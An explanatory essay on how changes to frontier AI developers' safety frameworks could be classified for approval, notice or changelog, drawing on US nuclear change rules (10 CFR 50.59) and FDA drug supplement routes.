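# Who must approve a change to an AI safety framework: sorting revisions into approval, notice and changelog

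## What has to be decided when a safety framework is changed

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models states which model abilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023. METR (2025), in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve by December 2025, including those of Meta, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023.

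Most frameworks pair capability thresholds with safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. A safeguard is a protective measure it requires, such as security for the model's files or limits on its use. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models that can do this, Anthropic promises to maintain filters against dangerous requests, controls on trusted users who are exempt from those filters, a continual search for ways around the filters, and security measures.

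Such a pairing protects people only if tests reveal that a model has the ability, somebody decides that the result counts and that the safeguards are good enough, and people outside the company have enough information to notice if it breaks its commitments. A revision, meaning any change to the text from a corrected typo to a rewrite, can affect any of these parts.

### Why the text has to change

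All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries learned gradually from accidents, whereas AI developers have to write rules for abilities that models may not have yet, so some of the rules will be wrong. A test that once separated safe models from dangerous ones can become too easy, a threshold can turn out to be too vague to apply, or a danger can appear that nobody had listed. A threshold can also be too strict. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, said in its policy that it might raise its threshold if models beyond it proved safe. A Californian law and an EU code of practice now call on developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

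Loosening a rule can be a reasonable way to correct a mistake, but a developer free to do that is also free to drop a promise once it becomes burdensome. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without a changelog, a dated public list of changes. It seems fairly clear that commitments do get looser. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at Oxford, compared successive versions of frameworks and classed three quarters of the important changes to existing commitments as weakening, removing or relocating them.

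The length of an edit does not show how important it is. Google DeepMind once reissued its framework with the spelling of a contributor's surname corrected. According to Zhu, Meta replaced its framework without changing the version number and deleted a few words from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones elsewhere. California law attaches duties to any "material modification" of a framework, but Zhu notes that the statute does not define the term, so it does not settle which edits are important either.

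### Five screening questions

One way to avoid arguing over what "material" means is to put the same fixed questions to every proposed revision. These are screening questions, and the following five serve for the rest of the comparison:

1. Does the revision raise, narrow or blur a capability threshold?
2. Does it lower a safeguard or make it optional?
3. Does it make testing or monitoring less likely to find a danger?
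4. Does it move a decision to someone less independent?
5. Does it let outsiders see less?

This is a working list that no regulator or developer has adopted. Each question can be answered "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". A finding consists of an answer and the reasons for it.

Raising a threshold lets a model become more dangerous before the stronger protection begins. Narrowing a threshold makes it cover fewer situations. Blurring a threshold is harder to spot, because it stays where it was but readers lose the means of telling whether a model has crossed it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to mention progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 the company changed the comparison to "historical rates", with no multiple and no period. Two careful readers who could have reached roughly the same answer with the older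 wording might not with the newer wording.

Changing a verb can make a safeguard optional. Zhu ranks the wording developers use by strength, with "must", "will" and plain statements of present practice at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally recommendations. Replacing a verb with a lower-ranked one loosens a commitment even if the description of the measure stays the same. Other changes are more obvious. For example, Meta's 2026 framework replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the consequence for models that reach its "high" risk level, and Meta's changelog listed the change.

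Questions about testing are often the hardest to answer from the text alone. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That may well be true, but a reader cannot know from the two numbers alone whether testing every six months finds more dangers or fewer, so the answer is "cannot tell" until the developer supplies evidence.

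Independence here means how little the person deciding stands to lose by refusing. If a company delays a product, a government body loses nothing, a director loses something, and the manager whose team built the product loses a good deal. In one of Zhu's examples, a revision replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". That phrase could mean the same three councils or a single executive, so this change is also a "cannot tell".

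Outsiders include the public, governments and the external researchers who test models. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, promised to continue enabling external research and government access for its releases. The 2025 version has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion. The answer is therefore yes to the question about what outsiders see, and probably also to the one about testing, since outside testers find things that a company's own staff miss. This overlap is fine because catching changes matters more than keeping the categories separate.

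All five questions look only for loosening, so the answer to each is no for a revision that adds a threshold or promises more frequent tests. Zhu's definition of a material change, by contrast, counts movement in either direction along six dimensions: scope, threshold or trigger, who acts, strength of obligation, how much the developer discloses, and what follows from a test result. When a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu records it as weakened. The same rule suits screening, because otherwise a developer might offset a definite loss with a vague improvement. For the same reason, the questions apply to each change separately, even when one rewrite contains a hundred.

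There is some evidence that written rules help two people give the same answers. Zhu had an AI model apply a fixed set of rules to 710 commitments in three separate runs, and the runs agreed closely on which changes were material, at 0.92 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But all three runs used the same model and instructions, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes. The result suggests that rules of this kind are clear enough to follow, but it is only weak evidence of how a company's lawyers would answer when a release date depends on the answer.

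Whoever designs the process also has to decide whether "cannot tell" counts as a yes or a no. If it counts as a no, the most vaguely written changes get through most easily. If it counts as a yes, drafters have a reason to write clearly and attach their evidence, though some harmless changes will wait longer than they should.

### Five routes for a revision

A finding has to set something in motion. The escalation path is the route it sets off: who must hear of the change or agree to it, and when. From the strictest to the lightest, the routes are these:

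| Route | What the developer must do | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval by an outside body | Obtain the agreement of a regulator, AI safety institute or independent auditor before the change takes effect | The old text stays in force |
| Prior approval by the board | Obtain the agreement of the company's directors before the change takes effect | The old text stays in force |
| Advance notice with a power to object | Announce the change and wait a fixed time, during which a named body may halt it | The new text takes effect |
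| Publication with reasons | Publish the new text and the reasons for it when the change takes effect or soon after | The new text is already in force |
| Periodic changelog | Add the change to a dated public list at regular intervals | The new text is already in force |

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced models. A tier is a class of revisions that all follow the same route. A system does not need five tiers and may use only two routes.

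Prior approval and advance notice differ in what happens when an overworked or timid reviewer does nothing. Under prior approval the change is blocked, so the developer suffers the delay and has a strong reason to supply a complete file. Under advance notice the change goes through, so the body with the power to object has to act quickly. Publication with reasons gives nobody a veto. Any pressure comes afterwards, when critics can compare the reasons with the text, employees can protest, and a regulator with other powers may take an interest. A periodic changelog keeps a record with little effort, but a reader may learn of a change months after a model has been released under it.

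The order ranks the routes by their form, which may not match their effect. A board of founders and early investors that has never refused a proposal probably restrains a company less than a regulator with ten days to object. A change can also take more than one route. For example, a change that needs the board's consent can still appear in the changelog afterwards.

Current practice falls mostly in the middle and lower part of the table. In the versions METR compared, Magic required board approval, with advice from outside experts, before raising its threshold. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, left approval to a committee of its own executives, and Microsoft had its Chief Responsible AI Officer review updates before adopting them. None of the update clauses METR collected from the twelve frameworks gave an outside body a veto.

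### Two ways to sort a revision wrongly

A missed revision is an important revision placed in too low a tier. Suppose a developer's editors tidy up the chapter on testing and change "we test every model before release" to "we test every major model before release". They record the edit as stylistic, so it goes into the yearly changelog. Eight months later the company releases a small, cheap model without testing it, and the model turns out to give competent advice on growing a dangerous virus.

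A needless escalation is a harmless revision that is sent to a higher tier than necessary. Suppose another developer wants to replace an old biology exam for its models with a harder one on the same subjects. Its rules require it to send every edit of the testing chapter to a regulator, which takes five months to reply. The delay makes the company less safe, because staff keep using the old exam, which no longer separates a worrying model from an ordinary one now that every recent model scores full marks.

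For any given set of questions, reading the answers more cautiously means fewer important revisions are missed but more are escalated needlessly. Staff notice the resulting delays at once and complain, while a missed revision can go unnoticed for years, and the people it endangers may never hear of it. The pressure to relax the rules will therefore probably be steady, and much stronger than the pressure to tighten them. But sending every revision through the strictest route is a poor solution, because a regulator that receives two hundred corrections of spelling and terminology a year will start to skim and may miss an important change.

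### Who chooses the tier

The analysis so far assumes that somebody honest and attentive answers the screening questions. Under self-classification, the organisation making the change decides which tier it falls in. This is natural, because the developer has the text first and knows what it meant to do. But the strictest route then applies only when the developer's own answers lead to it. A rule that requires a regulator's consent for every weakened safeguard does not take effect if the developer files the weakening as a clarification. Good tiers with careless classification may protect less than crude tiers with a reliable check, so the choice of who classifies changes deserves as much attention as the tiers.

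People who draft a change can get this wrong even in good faith, because they know why they made it and read it in that light. In May 2025 Anthropic described an update as a "minor revision" although it removed two groups of insiders (staff who might steal a model's files) from the scope of a security standard. Anthropic published its reasons, and they may be sound, but the answer to the question about safeguards is still yes. By the stricter of Zhu's two counts, developers' accounts of a revision left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones.

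A second reader inside or outside the company can check the classification before the change takes effect, or an inspector can later sample the revisions that the developer filed as minor. Either needs something to check against, and the easiest thing for a developer to provide is its five written answers with the reasons for each.

Other fields have sorted changes into tiers for much longer than AI developers have, so their rules are examples of how approval, notice and checks on self-classification work in regular use. But they are no guide to where the cut-offs for AI should lie, because reactors and medicines have measured risks and a licensing authority that can withhold permission, while most AI safety frameworks are voluntary or only lightly regulated.

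## US nuclear plants: one "yes" sends the change to the regulator

A company that operates a nuclear power reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety. To get one, it files a safety analysis report describing the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it would. Over the decades a plant runs, staff replace pumps, rewrite operating procedures and redo calculations. Under section 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company itself works out which of these changes it may make alone and which need the NRC's agreement first.

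According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a company asks whether the NRC has to review a change only after it has satisfied itself, through ordinary engineering work, that the change is safe. The institute, which represents the industry, also wrote in *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024), its guidance for newer reactor designs, that section 50.59 "is not a determination of safety". A "yes" therefore means that the regulator wants to check the engineers' work, without implying that the work is bad. This probably makes honest answers easier to give. Staff at an AI developer would also find it easier to report that a revision lowers a safeguard if the report did not accuse a colleague of recklessness.

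### From the quick screen to the eight questions

The company first checks whether another rule governs the change. Changes to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, always need a licence amendment, so they skip the remaining steps. Some subjects, such as security plans, have their own change rules. Section 50.59 does not cover routine maintenance or changes to job titles and reporting lines. If a project falls under several rules, each part follows the rule that governs it. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), its notice explaining the current version of section 50.59, the NRC wrote that these exclusions exist to prevent duplicate reviews, not to let companies avoid change control.

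The next step is screening, a quick check that lets trivial changes drop out. A modification counts as a "change" only if it affects what a piece of equipment must do according to the safety analysis, how staff perform or control that function, or a calculation showing that the equipment will work. In practice, companies look for adverse effects. The size of the effect doesn't matter at this stage, according to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for its inspectors. A change goes on to the full evaluation if it has both good and bad effects, or if the company cannot rule out an adverse effect. This adds fairly little work, because the full evaluation still takes place inside the company.

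Searching the safety report for a part's name is not enough to tell whether a change to that part needs a check. The report may describe a pump without mentioning its bearings, but new bearings still need a check because they could reduce the pump's flow. Similarly, an edit to a glossary definition in an AI safety framework can narrow a capability threshold thirty pages away, and a reviewer who reads only the chapter on thresholds will miss it.

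In the full evaluation, the company asks whether the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident that the report already analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident that the report already analyses;
4. more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction;
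5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not analyse;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not analyse;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses to show that the plant meets its requirements.

A single "yes" requires a licence amendment. A company cannot offset a higher chance of an accident with a lower radiation dose, or use one improvement to excuse an unrelated loss elsewhere. It must evaluate the parts of a project separately unless they depend on each other to work. The NRC worried that companies would otherwise bundle changes to hide the bad ones among the good. The five screening questions for AI frameworks apply to each change separately for the same reason.

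### Limits and methods

The seventh question concerns the numbers used to judge whether a barrier is sound. A power reactor usually has three barriers: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment building. For each, the safety report limits quantities such as pressure, with each limit set far enough from the point of failure to give some confidence that the barrier will hold. This question makes no allowance for "minimal" changes. Even making a limit stricter needs the NRC's prior approval, because the agency regards any change to these numbers as a fundamental alteration of the design. For medicines, by contrast, some tightening changes can take effect at once.

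A company has much more freedom as long as it stays within the limits. In one NRC example, a plant's safety report lists the flow of its emergency pumps as 700 gallons of water per minute, but tests show that they now deliver only 500. The company redoes its safety analysis with the same method and finds that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its limits. It may then keep the pumps and revise the report without NRC approval, unless another rule or question requires it. In another example, a company finds an error in its calculation of metal fatigue in the cooling pipes, and the corrected figure exceeds the limit. The company needs approval to accept a looser fatigue criterion.

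The eighth question covers the calculations a company uses to check that it stays within the limits. If a company could change these freely, it could write a more generous method into the safety report this year, then next year make a physical change that passes only under the new method. Neither step would reach the regulator. The NRC therefore treats a change to the calculations in the report as a change to the plant.

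A company may alter part of a method without approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". "Conservative" means the new method makes the plant look worse by bringing the result closer to the limit. "Essentially the same" means any difference is within the margin of error for that kind of analysis and does not decide whether the plant passes. The company may also switch to a different method that the NRC has already approved for the intended use.

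The NRC illustrates this with the calculation of how pipes respond to an earthquake. One input, called damping, describes how quickly the shaking dies away. If an engineer raises the assumed damping from 0.5 to 2 percent, the calculated stress falls even though the pipes haven't changed. This change needs approval unless the engineer is following a complete method that the NRC has already accepted with the higher value. Installing a more accurate instrument and entering its smaller error into an unchanged calculation counts as a change to the plant, so only the other seven questions apply.

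The eighth question is the closest nuclear equivalent of asking whether a revision makes testing less likely to find a danger. An AI developer can make a model look safer by changing how it scores a biology test, without changing the model. The nuclear approach would be to run the old and new tests on the same model and send the change for approval if the new result is more reassuring. That works well for a change in scoring but less well for a harder test, because the model will score lower and look safer even if the new test measures danger better. The developer would have to reset the score that counts as dangerous at the same time, and somebody would have to check that it is equivalent to the old one.

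### What follows from the answers

If any answer is yes, the company applies for an amendment and waits. In the meantime, it may install the new equipment at its own risk if the installation itself needs no approval, but it cannot put the equipment into use. Several commenters on the 1998 draft of the current rule asked for a lighter form of approval, such as a letter, for changes that leave the licence and its technical specifications untouched. The NRC had used a second kind of approval, called an authorisation, until 1974. It declined to bring back something similar, partly because the amendment process lets the public participate.

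Under new hearing rules described in the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, contested amendments generally go on a track that usually has a 12-month schedule. The simplest cases, including amendments that follow a template the NRC has already approved, go on a faster track.

If every answer is no, the company makes the change and keeps a written evaluation explaining why it needed no amendment. At least once every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change made this way and a summary of its evaluation. It keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years. In the terms used for AI frameworks, the two main routes are prior approval by an outside body and a periodic changelog with reasons, with no route between them.

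Companies must report only the changes that reached the eight questions, so the NRC will normally learn of changes that dropped out at the screening stage only if an inspector asks for the file. Inspectors have instructions to review such files independently and confirm that the company was right to stop there. This checks the company's own classification, but only after the change and only for the files the inspectors pick. Anyone copying the system should probably add a one-line public entry for every change that drops out, which would take little effort and let outsiders look for mistakes.

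A plant can also differ from its safety report without anybody having proposed a change, for example because a worker fitted the wrong valve or the plant never quite matched the drawings. If the company decides to leave the difference in place, it must evaluate it under section 50.59 as if it were a new proposal. A similar rule for AI developers would cover the case in which staff stop running a test and somebody later edits the framework to match. Even if the company called the edit a correction, it would still have to answer all the questions.

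### The 1999 revision

Until 1999, a company needed approval for any change involving an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", if a new type of accident or malfunction "may be created", or if the change reduced the "margin of safety" behind a technical specification. Read literally, "may be increased" would send almost every change to the regulator, because hardly anyone can prove that a change to a complicated plant has no chance of increasing any risk. The rule never defined "margin of safety", and companies and the NRC disagreed for years about what it meant.

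According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, companies prepared amendment requests for many changes with little or no effect on the plant, and the NRC had to review them. Companies even abandoned some beneficial changes when they learned they needed an amendment. This evidence comes from the industry that wanted the rule relaxed, but the NRC agreed that a strict reading had imposed a significant burden "with no clear safety benefits". The NRC also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because people confused whether a change was safe with whether it needed approval.

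The new text replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase" and "may be created" with "would create". For radiation doses, the NRC could say fairly exactly what "minimal" means. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the distance between the current calculated dose and the legal limit:

*largest minimal increase = 0.1 × (legal limit − current dose)*

If the NRC has set a lower guideline value for that type of accident, the total must also stay below it. The examples below come from the 1999 notice, and their doses are in rem, a unit of radiation dose. The limit is 300 rem to the thyroid for the first three and 5 rem to the whole body for the last.

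| Accident | Dose before (rem) | Dose after (rem) | Largest minimal increase (rem) | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped or damaged fuel | 50 | 70 | 25 | No |
| Burst steam generator tube | 25 | 29 | 27.5 | No |
| Dropped or damaged fuel | 25 | 65 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of cooling water, dose to control room staff | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The last row shows how the allowance shrinks as a plant approaches the limit. An increase of half a rem would be trivial in the other cases, but here it takes up half of the remaining margin.

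Nobody found a comparable formula for the chance of an accident. William Travers, then the NRC's senior staff manager, told the commissioners in *Plans for Final Rule* (1999) that his staff had tried to produce a number and failed. He also wrote that engineers who judge probability in words cannot in practice distinguish a "minimal" increase from a "negligible" one. The NRC used examples and categories instead. An increase counts as more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. Breaking a specific commitment to have backup equipment, or to keep two systems physically separate, always counts as more than minimal.

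This matters for AI frameworks because they contain few quantities like a radiation dose. A regulator could not limit a developer to a tenth of the distance to a dangerous level of biological ability, since nobody can measure that distance. It could instead copy the other approach and list the kinds of edit that always need approval, such as removing a second, independent check on a test result.

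The undefined "margin of safety" was harder to replace. The NRC rejected the option of controlling every input to the relevant calculations as too restrictive. Many in the industry supported deleting the criterion. The NRC instead replaced it with the seventh and eighth questions, reasoning that the margins worth protecting lie in the limits and in the caution built into the methods. It wanted firm control over the methods because it had loosened several other criteria.

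### Many small increases

A rule that allows small increases must account for how they add up. Engineers must measure each change against the plant as it stands after the earlier ones, so the allowance for radiation doses shrinks with each step, but it never reaches zero. Suppose a plant starts at 25 rem with a limit of 300 and takes the full allowance ten times. Its calculated dose would rise to about 204 rem, leaving 35 percent of the original distance to the limit, and the NRC would not have approved any of the ten steps in advance. This is an extreme case, because a guideline value usually stops the sequence much earlier. With a guideline of 75 rem, as in the fuel examples, a full second step would exceed the guideline.

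The NRC saw this problem and proposed in its draft that companies report how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents and safety margins, so that its staff could track the combined effect. Many commenters objected that this was burdensome and would require them to put numbers on judgements they had made in words. The NRC dropped the proposal, saying that the specific criteria and the existing duty to update the safety report were enough.

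That answer is reasonable for doses, where a fixed legal limit caps the total. It is weaker for the chance of an accident or malfunction, where the comparison is mostly in words, and it would be weaker still for an AI framework. A developer could change "must" to "will" in one year, "will" to "aim to" in the next and "aim to" to "may consider" in the third, and each change would look small on its own. Screening every revision against the last externally approved version, as well as the previous version, would catch this.

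Measuring from the current plant also means that a company that improves its plant has a lower ceiling for its next increase. A plant with a calculated dose of 50 rem may go up to 75 in one step. If it first cuts the dose to 25, the next step may take it only to 52.5. Some commenters on the 1998 draft complained about this. A developer that voluntarily tightened its framework would face the same problem if regulators measured every later change from the tighter text, and might leave the improvement out of the document.

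### Plans and commitments

Section 50.59 mostly covers physical things. The closest parallel to an AI safety framework is in section 50.54, which sets licence conditions and has separate rules for changing the quality assurance programme, the security plans and the emergency plan. These documents are mostly commitments about what people will do, who will check it and how fast they will respond.

Section 50.54(a) covers the quality assurance programme, which describes how a company makes sure that work on the plant meets its standards. A company may change the programme without prior approval if the change does not reduce the commitments that the NRC accepted, and it reports the change with its periodic update of the safety report. If a change does reduce those commitments, the company must first submit it to the NRC, with the reason for it and an explanation of why the programme still meets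 the legal criteria. The company may treat the change as accepted when the NRC confirms this in writing or after 60 days, whichever comes first, unless the agency tells it otherwise. The company therefore has to seek prior approval, but the process works like advance notice if the NRC does not respond.

The same paragraph lists some edits that do not count as reductions, including replacing specific job titles with generic ones and adopting a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved. Reorganisations are also on the list, provided the people responsible for quality keep the authority and independence they need. A list like this would save an AI developer from sending every change of job title to a regulator. The condition about independence also makes it harder to hide a transfer of power in a reorganisation.

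Under section 50.54(p), a company needs prior approval to change its security plan if the change would decrease the plan's effectiveness. Otherwise, it may make the change and must report it within two months. Section 50.54(q) has a similar test for emergency plans, but specifies that a change reduces effectiveness if it reduces the company's capability to perform an emergency planning function. If the change does not reduce effectiveness, the company must keep an analysis showing this and send the NRC a summary within 30 days of putting the change into effect.

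These deadlines are much shorter than the 24 months in section 50.59, and the tests are simpler to apply to a text. A careful reader can often answer "Does this reduce a commitment?" by comparing two versions. Answering "Does this reduce effectiveness?" requires judging what the change will do in practice, but the question protects better against a change that keeps the wording and removes the staff. The AI screening questions need to include both kinds.

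In an emergency, Section 50.54(x) lets a company depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications if immediate action is necessary to protect the public and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. At an operating reactor, a licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the company must then notify the NRC promptly. The exception covers actions taken during the emergency and does not change the licence, so a company cannot use it to make a lasting change. An AI developer would want a similar exception, for example to cut off access to a model during an attack when its framework requires a slower procedure.

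### San Onofre and the dispute over methods

The best-known dispute over section 50.59 concerns San Onofre, a plant on the California coast. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in both working reactors in 2010 and 2011. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes that carry hot radioactive water from the reactor past clean water, which boils to drive the turbine. The new generators differed from the old ones in several ways. The company asked for amendments to some related technical specifications but judged that the replacement as a whole did not need an amendment.

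In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, less than a year after the reactor had restarted. Tubes had been vibrating against each other and wearing thin because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the flow conditions inside the generator. The company closed both reactors permanently in 2013.

In 2012 the NRC's inspection team questioned whether the company had properly evaluated changes in the computer programs used for stress calculations, an issue the eighth question covers. In 2014 the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, reported that NRC inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to find weaknesses in the company's screening and evaluation. Inspection is meant to catch companies that misclassify their own changes, and it failed here even though inspectors looked at the file.

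It remains disputed whether the replacement needed an amendment and whether a review would have caught the fault. The programs that the team questioned dealt with stress in the metal, but the fault came from an error in predicting the flow of steam and water, so an amendment review prompted by those programs might not have examined the flow predictions. But reviewers with the whole design could have asked why it differed from the old one, which nobody outside the project had to ask under the route the company took. San Onofre is good evidence that a company's classification and a later inspection can both fail, but much weaker evidence that prior approval would have caught the fault.

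A draft NRC rule of July 2026 would relax the eighth question. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports that companies could change some methods that currently need NRC review, provided they adopt an acceptable programme for verifying and validating them. They could also use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal, which the agency declined to allow in 1999 without more fundamental changes to the rule. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

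The first proposal would replace approval of each method with approval of the process that produces methods. That could work well if the process is good, and it would reduce the workload of the agency's reviewers, who are in short supply. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* describes unusually high staff losses at the NRC and plans to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were the most experienced. Prior approval depends on skilled reviewers, and an AI safety institute that had to approve framework revisions would be hiring from a much smaller pool of experts.

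## Medicines: four routes from prior approval to an annual report

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for sale in the United States, its approval covers the active ingredient, the recipe, the factory, the tests on each batch and the wording of the label. Companies keep changing all of these for as long as they sell the medicine. A nuclear operator either waits for the regulator's approval or reports the change up to two years later, but a drug company has two more routes in between.

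The rules are in section 314.70 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), requires a company to tell the FDA about every change to a condition of its approval that the approval does not already allow for. The company must also assess the effects of a manufacturing change before selling any medicine made with it. The route depends on the change's potential to harm the medicine's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as far as these affect its safety or effectiveness. For the first three routes, the company files a supplement, which is a request to amend the approval.

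| Route | Test | Example | Waiting time | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Substantial potential for harm | A new method of sterilising the product | Until the FDA approves; the section sets no deadline | Refuse, so the old version stays in use |
| Notice 30 days before distribution | Moderate potential for harm | Relaxing a limit to match an official pharmacopoeia, the reference book of drug standards | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement | Within 30 days, require prior approval or missing data; later, refuse and order the company to stop distribution |
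| Notice with immediate effect | The change belongs to a category the FDA has designated | An extra test that gives more assurance of purity | None once the FDA has the supplement | Refuse later and order the company to stop distribution |
| Annual report | Minimal potential for harm | Replacing a machine with one of the same design | None | Nothing specific to this route, so the FDA relies on its general powers |

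The terms "substantial", "moderate" and "minimal" are no more precise than the words the nuclear regulator uses, so the FDA lists examples for each. A company that changes a step in sterile production cannot argue that the risk is only moderate, because the list puts such changes under prior approval. The FDA can also issue guidance that moves a type of change to a lighter route, which companies must then use, but this provision does not let it move changes to a heavier route. This lets the FDA act on experience without rewriting the regulation, but it also means that changes can move to lighter routes over time with little public argument.

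The second row of the table shows a loosening that does not need prior approval. The company is following a standard set by someone else, and the change must still be consistent with FDA requirements. Similarly, an AI developer could have a lighter route for adopting a weaker test that an independent standards body had already adopted. If the developer wrote the standard itself, or dominated the committee that did, the change should go through the ordinary route.

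### Thirty days to object

The 30-day route includes a quick check on how the company classified the change. The company explains the basis for the change and says when it will happen. Within the 30 days, the FDA only has to tell the company if the change belongs in the highest tier or the file is incomplete, not decide whether the change is good. Checking the tier takes much less work than a full review, so an AI safety institute with few staff could probably manage it.

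If the FDA does not respond, the company may start selling the changed product at its own risk. The supplement is still pending, and the agency can refuse it months later and order the company to stop distribution. Under the nuclear rule on quality assurance programmes, by contrast, a company may treat its change as accepted after 60 days without a response.

A later refusal is useful only if the company can still undo the change. A drug company can stop shipping a product, although some patients will already have taken it. An AI developer can restore the old wording of its framework and cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has published the model's files under the looser wording, it cannot recall them. A 30-day notice is therefore poorly suited to any revision that would allow such a release.

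The annual report is the least demanding route, but it requires more than a changelog usually does. The company must fully describe each manufacturing change, give its date, state that it has assessed the effects and include the data from its tests. The weakness is that the FDA may learn of a wrongly classified change almost a year after patients started taking the product.

### Strengthening a warning and weakening one

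Labels are the part of the drug system most like an AI safety framework, because changing a label means changing its wording. The FDA requires prior approval, the strictest route, for any label change unless it fits one of a few exceptions. Editorial corrections, for example, go in the annual report.

The most important exception depends on whether the change makes the label more or less cautious. As soon as the FDA receives its supplement, a company with new information may add or strengthen a warning, a statement about overdose or an instruction that makes the drug safer to use. It may also delete an unsupported claim that the drug works. It has to wait for approval to weaken a warning or add a claim. If stronger warnings also had to wait, patients would take the drug without them in the meantime, but a delay to a weaker warning usually just leaves an overcautious label in place for longer.

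The company can use the exception only if it has reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm. It still needs prior approval to change the summary at the top of the label, even to make it more cautious.

The Supreme Court considered this exception in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a physician assistant gave her the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by "IV push", an injection directly into a vein, and the drug apparently entered an artery. According to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Wyeth v. Levine*, Levine sued because the label did not tell clinicians to use an intravenous drip instead. A jury awarded her damages. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it could not obey both state law, which required a better warning, and the federal rules on labels.

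The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own under the exception, and there was no evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. According to the FDA Law Blog, the trial court had noted that the FDA had received reports of 20 amputations since the 1960s. The ruling turned the permission to strengthen a warning into something close to a duty, since a company with that permission can no longer easily blame the regulator for a weak warning. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to keep a weak safeguard and say it was waiting for approval to improve it.

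The U.S. Department of Justice had supported a narrower reading, writing in its brief that the FDA allowed changes without prior approval only to address "newly discovered risks" supported by sufficient evidence. On that reading, a clearer warning about an injury known for decades would probably have had to wait for approval. The court's summary, reprinted in Case Clips (2009), an Indiana courts digest, calls Wyeth's own narrow reading "cramped".

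Later cases show the limits of the ruling. Bexis, a blogger on the defence side of drug litigation, lists a 2010 case in which a patient argued that the painkiller Motrin should have carried a warning about severe skin reactions. The court barred the claim because the FDA had already rejected that warning. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2019), companies have also regained much of their protection from lawsuits over changes that fall outside the exception.

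The Motrin case also shows why it isn't always clear whether a change makes a label "stronger". The FDA rejected the proposed warning even though it would have added a danger to the label. Too many warnings can make the important ones easy to miss, and a frightening one can lead patients to stop taking a drug they need. Even the change Levine wanted involved a trade-off, because a drip takes longer to set up and some patients need the drug quickly.

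AI frameworks would have the same problem. A stricter filter on biology questions makes it harder to get help with a weapon, but it also blocks people working on vaccines. A promise to test more often for hacking ability may take staff away from the biology tests. Mixed revisions like these still count as weakenings. The immediate route suits revisions that tighten one commitment and leave the others unchanged, and the developer should still have to file them so that a reviewer can object later.

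European rules on medicines normally treat tightening the limits in a product's specification as a minor change, but not if the company is responding to unexpected events during manufacture. A sudden tightening can be a sign that something has gone wrong, and the regulator needs to know about the problem as well as the new limits. A developer that tightens its framework after an incident, as OpenAI did in August 2026, should be free to do so immediately but should report the reason at the same time.

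### Change plans agreed in advance

A company that expects to make a certain kind of change can first send the FDA a plan for checking the result. The plan, often called a comparability protocol, sets out the tests the company will run and the results that would show that the change does no harm. The plan itself needs prior approval, but changes made under it may then qualify for a lighter route, because the FDA has already reviewed how they will be checked.

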